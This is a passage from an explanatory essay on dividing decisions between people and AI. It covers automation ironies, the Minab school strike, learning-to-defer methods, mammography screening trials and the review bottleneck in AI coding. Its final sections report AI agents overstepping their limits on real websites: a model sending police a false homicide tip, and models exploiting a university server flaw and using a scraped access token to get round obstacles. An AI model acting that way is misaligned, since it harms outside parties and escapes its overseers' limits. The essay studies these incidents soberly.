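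The results are also hard to interpret because Liu and Wu don't state how often GPT-5.2 was right. Doctors who shared responsibility and doctors who got reminders both changed their answers more often than the others, but only those with reminders became more accurate. The session took about ten minutes, including a questionnaire, so doctors had less than a minute per case. On a busy ward, alert fatigue could make the reminders less effective. A larger trial should compare the reminders with a neutral prompt and report separately how doctors respond to right and wrong advice.

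### The ironies of automation

These remedies assume that the person knows enough to judge the machine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can destroy this ability. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, whose designers often saw operators as unreliable and automated as much of the operators' work as possible. The operators then had to watch the machine and take over when it failed, which can be harder than their earlier work.

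Taking control by hand requires practice. An experienced operator can bring a process back to its target with a few well-timed adjustments, while someone out of practice may overcorrect and send it swinging back and forth. Operators also need to understand the process to work out what has gone wrong, and they build that understanding by applying what they know and seeing the results. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, but that their successors would never have had that experience.

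Watching an automated system is also difficult, because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. If engineers introduced a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, nobody can check each decision as it happens.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't prepare them for a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general ways to diagnose faults.

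Her argument applies most directly to autonomous systems. Users of a data tool still make every decision and so keep some of their skill. But if the tool takes over the searching or the first reading, they can get worse at those tasks even though they make the final choice.

### Colonoscopy without AI

A Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), offers some evidence of such a loss. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The study covered four centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Nineteen experienced doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

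The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Missing an adenoma matters because a doctor can usually remove it before it becomes dangerous.

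The doctors may have searched less thoroughly once they were used to the AI's markers, but the study can't establish this because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed, including the workload. The centres performed 74% more colonoscopies in the second period than in the first (1,382, including 734 with AI). Doctors who were more tired or had less time for each patient might find fewer adenomas for that reason alone.

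The detection rate with the AI switched on raises the same doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI and 22.4% without it, but both rates were below the rate before the AI arrived. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could replace, or the patients or working conditions had become less favourable. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or disappear once doctors learned to switch between working with and without the AI.

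A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year, then compare how all the doctors perform without it. Until someone runs such a test, the Polish result is a reason to keep measuring how well doctors perform unaided. Regular sessions without AI could protect their skill, but patients in those sessions would miss any benefit the AI offers.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

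Military targeting teams have much less time for checking than radiologists do. The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir's software, combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours when they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, though this isn't the time anyone spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and planners can prepare targets before a war. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

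One of the strikes that day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182.

Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. US officials believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to sources cited by Egypt Independent. The accounts differ on why nobody caught the mistake:

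- Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, blamed a failure of basic targeting standards. He told The Intercept (2026) that old imagery is common and that a targeter should treat an image as only a starting point.
- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The targeting platform itself displayed such warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
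- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's investigation found that both old intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had contributed.

O'Connor reports that former officials say the AI-supported systems in the war largely did what their programmers intended. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision in Minab. Both could be true even if people relied too much on the system, because software can work as designed and still pass on an old error, and a person can approve a recommendation without having time to question it.

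If the reports from CNN's sources and Bloomberg are both correct, officials made both errors described above. They accepted a wrong recommendation and ignored a correct warning, possibly from the same platform. Simply trusting the machine more or less would then not have solved the problem. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, but this takes time as well as skill.

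People also made such mistakes before AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, which investigators blamed on errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies existing practice. He thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the results. He also wants militaries to ask for tools designed to prevent civilian harm, which they rarely do. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November Palantir was emphasising civilian protection in its marketing.

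The official findings could settle some of these questions. Investigators submitted them to US Central Command in April, Egypt Independent reported, and an official attributed the delay since then to a further review of failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded their release in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon hadn't published them by 26 November, so the public doesn't know how long anyone spent reviewing the Minab target or which warnings they saw.

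## Dividing cases between the person and the machine

Deferral is a middle way between data tools and autonomous systems, in which the machine decides some cases alone and passes the others to a person. Online platforms moderate posts this way, with software catching the obvious violations and people judging the rest. Each case has a single decision-maker, so nobody has to weigh the machine's advice against their own opinion, which people tend to do badly. Experiments in which people and AI divided the work have also had better results on average. The main difficulty is choosing which cases to pass to a person.

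### When to hand over a case

The machine should hand over a case when

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of the person's time.

Expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose an AI and a person share 100 cases, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard. The AI is right on 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, while the person is right on 85% of both.

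| Who decides | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Person alone | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| AI takes the easy cases, person the hard ones | 76 | 17 | 93 |
| Person takes 20 cases at random, AI the rest | 74.4 | 13 | 87.4 |

Giving the person the hard cases achieves complementarity, even though the person is less accurate overall than the AI. Giving the person 20 random cases does slightly worse than the AI alone, so the whole gain comes from knowing which cases are hard. Identifying the hard cases imperfectly still gives part of the gain. For example, if the person receives 12 hard cases and 8 easy ones, the total is 90.2.

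The cost of her time can change who should decide a case. If a mistake costs $100 and her time costs $10 a case, the AI's expected loss on a hard case is $40, compared with $25 for the person ($15 for her likely mistakes and $10 for her time), so the AI should hand it over. If her time cost $30, her total would be $45, and the AI should keep even the hard cases. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the same rule for any expert who charges a fee, including another AI model. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that pass work to experts with limited capacity, where the cost of handing over a case depends on how busy the experts already are.

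Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, simulated dividing 100 images between people and an AI. They used answers from online workers who had sorted the images into ten classes, some with advice from the AI, which classified 77 correctly. Compared with assigning each image to one unaided person, giving the AI every image raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, giving everyone AI advice raised it by 11.7, and dividing the images raised it by 19.5. In the divided version, the AI classified the 64 images it was most certain about, and 16 went to one person each, with AI advice. The time saved allowed four or five people to work on each of the remaining 20.

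The AI's certainty score was far more useful to software that chose whether a person or the AI should answer than to people who saw the score themselves. Those people gave less weight to wrong advice but also slightly less to right advice, and their accuracy hardly changed. The benefit of dividing the images also depended on people being good at the ones that were hard for the AI. In a subset of the data where the same images were hard for both, dividing them worked no better than full automation.

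### Learning which cases to pass on

The oldest kind of handover rule uses only the machine's confidence. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces work on machines that may decline to answer back to C. K. Chow in 1957. If a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and every handover carries a fixed penalty *c*, the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, it hands over every case where it is less than 80% sure.

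That rule ignores who receives the case. Passing on a blurred X-ray doesn't help if the radiologist can't read it either. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed "learning to defer", which accounts for the person's strengths and weaknesses. In the paper's experiments, learning to defer was more accurate than the older approach at every rate of handover, and the best models beat both the decision-maker and a model that answered every case.

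Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a simple way to train such a system, which is to treat "hand over" as one more possible answer. A model that sorts X-rays into healthy and ill then has three outputs, which are positive numbers *q* that add up to 1. Each training case needs the right answer and the person's answer. Training minimises

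−log *q*(right answer) − *m* log *q*(hand over),

where *m* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if she was wrong. When she was wrong, the model can reduce this loss only by learning the right answer. When she was right, handing over also earns credit.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output for each answer approaches that answer's chance of being right divided by 1 + *p*, where *p* is the person's chance of being right. The output for handing the case over approaches *p* / (1 + *p*). On a hard case in the example, the AI's best answer gets 0.60 / 1.85, or 0.32, and handing over gets 0.85 / 1.85, or 0.46, so the case goes to the person. On an easy case, the best answer gets 0.51, so the AI keeps the case.

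Mozannar and Sontag show that training the AI without regard to the person's accuracy can fail if the model is too simple to learn the whole task. In this approach, which may seem simpler, the AI trains on all the cases, the person's accuracy is estimated separately, and each case goes to whoever is more likely to be right. Suppose the person makes no mistakes on a large group of cases, and the model can draw only a straight line between healthy and ill patients. If no single line works for all the patients, training on every case produces a compromise that fits neither the large group nor the rest. A model trained to account for the person's accuracy can leave the large group to her and fit its line to the other cases.

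Campagner and colleagues cite a result by De Toni and colleagues that achieving complementarity through deferral is, in general, computationally infeasible. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is easier to minimise than the number of mistakes it stands in for, but it leads to the best rule only under ideal conditions. In practice, a hospital can hope for a good division of cases but has no guarantee of the best one.

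### Narrowing the options

A machine can also settle part of a case by ruling out some answers. For example, software might sort skin conditions into ten types. Its developers run it on past cases and find a cutoff that the right condition's score passes 90% of the time. For a new patient, the software lists every condition that passes the cutoff. As long as new patients resemble the past ones, about 90% of these lists, called prediction sets, contain the right condition. Harder cases may produce longer lists, such as five conditions instead of one.

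*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposes making the expert choose from the machine's list. She no longer has to judge when to trust the machine, but she is always wrong when the list omits the right answer. Suppose she is right 75% of the time alone. If 90% of the lists contain the right answer and she picks it from 88% of those, she is right 79% of the time. Longer lists might contain it 99% of the time, but if she then picks it from only 77% of those, she is right 76% of the time. The paper includes a method for finding the best balance and tests it in simulations.

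*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested such lists on people and found that they helped. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory doesn't settle how people should best use a list when they may also choose an answer outside it. Lists can also mislead people, as GPT-4's did in the study by Spitzer and colleagues, though GPT-4's lists came with no statistical guarantee.

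### How a handover rule can fail

An overconfident machine keeps cases it should hand to a person. If the AI in the example estimated its accuracy on the hard cases at 95%, it would keep all 100 cases, which would lead to five more mistakes than the correct division. As with a missed case of sepsis, nobody would notice these mistakes unless people checked a random sample of the cases the machine kept.

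A cutoff can also stop working when the data or the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial model on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. The newer version did better, but a clinic that hands over every mammogram with the top score would start handing over different ones without changing its rule. A new X-ray machine could shift the scores in a less helpful direction.

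A person's accuracy can also change over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was about 83% early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. They built a handover rule that learns how a person's accuracy usually varies over a session and also uses whether her recent answers were right. In simulations based on three people who had labelled images, it made the combined system 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a rule that assumed constant accuracy. Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern. Feedback on recent answers mattered more when the simulated person departed from that pattern, but the system gets feedback only on cases it hands over, so it can't detect that a tired person has recovered if it has stopped giving her work.

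The simulated people in that study don't change in response to the rule, as real people might. Someone who used to see 20 hard cases among 100 may tire faster when every case is hard, and she loses the easy ones that kept her in practice. Or she may do better because she has more time for each case. In the example, the division beats the AI alone only if she gets more than 60% of the hard cases right. At 70%, the total number of correct decisions is 90 instead of 93. A hospital therefore needs to measure how well its staff do on the cases they receive once the rule is in use.

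### The MASAI trial

Dividing work between people and AI has mainly been tested in breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority of women have no cancer and many countries are short of radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI.

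In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists looked at these marks after reading the image without them.

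The only decision the software made on its own was therefore whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram. At least one radiologist read every image and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, or took a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. Their instructions were to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

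Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how well the score separated easy cases from hard ones in the AI group:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. At that speed, radiologists would spend about 100 hours reading low-scoring mammograms for each cancer they found. For mammograms with a score of 10, they would spend about half an hour per cancer, even with two readers per mammogram.

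*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found in the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening hadn't detected and that were diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one.

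| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Using one reader instead of two might have let more cancers through, so the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, also matters. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which meets the trial's target of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports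 a 12% reduction in diagnoses after screening, but that is a difference of about 11 women and could be due to chance.

The 76 extra cancers are also hard to interpret. If only about 11 of them would otherwise have appeared as interval cancers, the rest would have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Detecting a cancer that would never have caused trouble is called overdiagnosis, and it harms patients by leading to unnecessary treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive (100 against 67). As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

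The MASAI trial tested AI that both sorted mammograms and marked suspicious spots. The sorting reduced the number of readings, while the scores and marks probably helped radiologists find more cancers, since removing a reader wouldn't normally do that. The trial is therefore good evidence that one radiologist with this AI can replace two for most women, but it doesn't show that sorting would be safe without the marks. It also involved only 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, and used one AI system and one make of X-ray machine.

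### The PRAIM study

PRAIM, a German study, was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use an AI viewer made by Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers.

The software labelled about 57% of mammograms "normal" and left roughly 40% unlabelled. If a radiologist judged an image unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and they and their colleagues decided whom to recall, so the software decided no case by itself. With the AI viewer, radiologists spent less time on images labelled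 normal, with a median reading time of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for unlabelled images.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). With AI, they recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000), though that difference could be due to chance.

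These results depend heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists read the images labelled normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the others. The two groups therefore differed before anyone read a mammogram. Random assignment prevents this in MASAI. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to estimate how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its label and the radiologists involved, and to give most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. Before this adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and radiologists recalled more women with AI (44.5 against 38.4).

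The adjustment passed several checks, including one that replaced the AI with a placebo, which made the apparent benefit almost vanish. Still, the adjustment can correct only for differences the researchers identified. PRAIM adds evidence from many more radiologists and five makes of X-ray machine, but MASAI is stronger evidence that AI caused the improvement.

### Leaving the normal mammograms unread

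Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal. The software would then have cleared more than half of the women on its own, which is deferral in the full sense. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer images to read, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Of the 154,891 women in the AI group whose mammograms the software had labelled normal, 20 turned out to have cancer.

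That count may be too low, because a radiologist who sees the label "normal" may look less carefully. Radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 images that the software rated normal when neither reader used the AI viewer, nearly twice the rate. The numbers are small and the radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so this is only a hint of automation bias. Interval cancers would give a better count, but Eisemann and colleagues didn't yet have that follow-up.

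Similarly, leaving images scored 1 to 7 unread in MASAI would have removed about two-thirds of the readings that remained in the AI group, but missed up to 6 of the 244 cancers found. Some women would still have needed a person's attention, whatever their score. About a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 followed symptoms they had reported themselves, such as a lump, and software that analyzes only the image has no access to those reports.

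## What is gained and lost when the person is taken out

The simplest argument for autonomous systems is that they save people time, as in mammography screening. A more ambitious argument is that a system free to choose its own actions will also become more capable than one that only advises. But nobody stops an autonomous system's mistakes before they take effect.

### Why agents might outperform tools

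Karnofsky proposed AI that shows its plans and leaves people to carry them out. Gwern, an independent writer, argues that such tools will lose out to agents, which act on their own, because agents are faster and learn better.

Removing the person can speed up trading. If a person accounts for half the time between a price change and an order, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the firm's speed. A rival that trades without a person has no such limit. As programs get faster, the person makes up more of the remaining delay, so a firm may gain by switching to a program that picks slightly worse trades but doesn't wait for a person. Gwern adds that people rarely want advice for its own sake, as when a driver wants directions only in order to arrive.

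A program can also learn more when it chooses its own training data. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 old scans and can pay doctors to label 1,000 of them for training a program. A random 1,000 will mostly show healthy patients. The program can learn more from the 1,000 scans it classifies with the least confidence. Gwern finds similar choices throughout machine learning, such as which part of an image to examine closely, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. Statisticians have long known that choosing measurements well can improve a study, sometimes by 50% or more compared with dividing them evenly.

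Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only report, which makes it a tool, so it should match a tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. Gwern states that the proof holds only if the agent has enough experience to learn when to stop acting.

Much of the argument that learning favours autonomy concerns a machine's internal choices, though. A program that picks its own training scans is still a data tool if a doctor makes every diagnosis. Language models get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, without acting in the world, although developers then use reinforcement learning to make them better agents. Learning favours autonomy most clearly where a machine must act to learn anything, as a robot does when it learns to grip a cup.

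The argument about speed is harder to answer, but a fast system can also lose money quickly. In 2012 a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American firm, cost it more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no firm could keep many people in its trading loop and stay profitable, and the few who remain may not find a fault before the losses mount. A firm can still limit its losses without having a person approve every order. For example, it can set a loss limit at which a program shuts down, which adds almost no delay.

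Tools that only advise people can also change the conditions they measure. When thousands of drivers follow the same map program, they alter the traffic it tracks, and Gwern notes that this can make driving in an area worse. Each driver approves only her own route, so no one approves the combined effect on traffic.

Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters can slow the move to agents, but expects people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse. The strength of that preference should depend on how much of a task's time is spent on human checking.

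### The speed limit set by human review

Suppose a task takes ten hours, eight to do and two to check. If a machine does the eight hours of work *k* times faster and a person still does the checking, the whole task becomes

10 / (2 + 8/*k*)

times faster. A machine that works ten times faster speeds up the task 3.6 times, and one that works a hundred times faster speeds it up 4.8 times. No machine can get past five. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and running more machines doesn't get round it. In an eight-hour day one person can check four such tasks, however many are waiting.

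The limit falls as checking takes longer. If the machine's work is unfamiliar and takes three hours to check, the limit falls to 3.3. If the person checks only one task in four, the average checking time per task drops to half an hour and the limit rises to 20, but three-quarters of the work goes out unchecked.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that ran into this limit. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

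| | Before the goal | At the end of the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. To see how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to developers whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% at first and reached roughly 1.5 times the old level as developers used AI more. The rest of the doubling happened for all developers at once in early 2026. AI may have caused all of that further rise or none of it, so its total effect was to raise output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times the old level.

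Developers don't seem to have reached the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the gain was concentrated in newer code. In code started before 2022, it was only about 12% and could have been due to chance. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so most firms should probably expect a smaller gain.

After the company gave its developers a tool, reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. People reviewed more code than before, but mostly by approving it without comment. The share of pull requests that got no human review rose from about 11% in early 2025 to about 32% by the end of the period.

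The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did quick bug fixes after AI-written changes. These measures would probably show a sudden collapse in quality, but more bad code could still have got through undetected, such as a security hole that nobody notices for a year or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. An AI reviewer may also overlook the same problems as the AI that wrote the code, and the study didn't test how independent the two were.

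In another 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Review may be one reason for the gap. Deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing that it is ready also take time, and faster coding doesn't by itself shorten any of these steps.

The same pressure appeared in a much smaller experiment at Microsoft, described in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026). Three teams of four researchers had 100 minutes and several AI tools to produce a paper. Observers logged 33 uses of AI and recorded no decision to accept, change or reject the output in 27 of them. Two teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One stopped using AI to design its experiment. An automated system given the same problem wrote a complete draft without anyone's help.

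Nobody scored the quality of that draft or of the teams' papers, and anyone might skip checks with only 100 minutes to work. An entry may also be missing from the log only because the observer was busy. Sankaran and Banerjee treat the session as a source of ideas for proper experiments, which is all it can support. One idea is to hold back new AI output until the team has dealt with the output it already has.

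### When chess players stopped helping their computers

Chess has one of the longest records of people and machines working together. A year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov in which each man had a computer beside him. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without computers a month earlier. He concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

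In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people enter with any combination of players and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. Kasparov credited their unusual skill at directing the programs to examine the right positions. At that time, people could still improve on programs that played better than they did, even if they weren't great players themselves.

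Gwern describes how the person's role shrank in chess played by human-computer teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer proposed several moves and the person picked one. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because a person on the other team had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help before the game, by preparing openings for the program to play.

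The 2007 date is an estimate based on teams' wins and losses. A firmer estimate would require matches between a program playing alone and the same program with a human partner, both on the same hardware. Without such matches, a team might have won because it had a better program or a faster computer. If 2007 is about right, human partners remained useful for roughly ten years after a machine first beat the world champion in a match.

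That period could be longer or shorter in other work. In chess, the person and the program both see the whole board, so the person can contribute only a different way of judging positions. A nurse who has talked to the patient can also contribute information the program doesn't have. However, a chess team finds out within hours whether its choices worked and can learn from thousands of games when to overrule the program, while many doctors never get such feedback.

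### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Google's self-driving car project began with something closer to driver assistance. Around 2013 it let employees try cars that steered and braked by themselves on motorways, provided the person behind the wheel kept watching the road. Cameras inside the cars filmed people using their phones, putting on make-up and napping at up to 56 miles an hour. John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, told reporters in 2017 that people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Google dropped the idea and worked only on cars that would never need a driver to step in.

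Bainbridge had described the same problem in automated plants, and a more reliable assistant would probably have made it worse.

Crash data from several studies are consistent with Google's reasoning, although each study measured something different:

| System | Who acts | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | The car | Human drivers in the same cities | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries |
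| Partial automation | The car steers and brakes while the driver watches | The same models without it | No convincing evidence of fewer crashes |
| Collision warning | The driver, after an alert | The same models without it | 27% fewer crashes into the car ahead |
| Collision warning with automatic braking | The car, if the driver doesn't brake | The same models without it | 50% fewer crashes into the car ahead |

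The Waymo figure covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and comes from the company's researchers. Their comparison group includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars with worn brakes. A sober, alert driver in a new car would be a harder standard, and the study doesn't show how much safer Waymo would be than such a driver. Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote staff when a situation is unclear, so the service still uses people, though not to drive.

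The other results come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body. Its 2024 work on partial automation covered BMW and Nissan models. A car with the feature may not be using it when it crashes, which makes any benefit or harm harder to detect.

The institute's 2017 figures on braking come closest to a direct test of a tool against an autonomous system. Both versions warn the driver of the same danger, but the one that also brakes if she doesn't prevents nearly twice as many crashes into the car ahead. Automatic braking works about as well in newer cars. A research partnership between carmakers and the US government reported in 2025 that it cut these crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023.

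Automatic braking works so well partly because it does one thing, in the second or two when a person would be too slow. The driver still steers and watches the road, and so stays in practice. Partial automation instead takes over the long, easy stretches and leaves the driver to handle sudden emergencies. A car's safety therefore depends less on how much of the driving it does than on whether people are good at the part left to them.

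### What Claude did on real websites

A car's software has to handle a fairly narrow set of situations, but an AI agent with a web browser can reach almost any system on the internet, including many whose owners never agreed to deal with it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described some of the results in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* in October 2026.

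The best-known case began on 18 July. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It left the name blank and sent the form.

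Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The company thinks the model was only producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible given the task, but the police still received a false statement.

The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator, the police confirmed in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in the second week of October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

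Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping. In one, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool on a university's website. It found a script there that would return any file on request, used it to copy the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the university's server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. It took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

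These agents did not meet the condition in Gwern's proof, which is that an agent must stop when it should to be at least as good as a tool. Here, a tool that reported "the university's page is not responding" would have been more useful to everyone.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company investigated itself and didn't say how many incidents it found or how many runs it examined. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude does such things once in a hundred tasks or once in a million.

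In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test conditions made trouble more likely. Ordinary users have the safeguards on and rarely ask the model to break into a system, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday use.

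### What a human approval step would have caught

A person who had to approve every form would very probably have stopped the police tip. She would have needed no expertise to know that a language model hadn't seen anyone near a murder scene. But she would have had to read the text, and a program that performs tasks on random web pages might first have sent her hundreds of harmless searches and newsletter sign-ups. Requiring approval only on police, court and medical websites would have given her far less to read.

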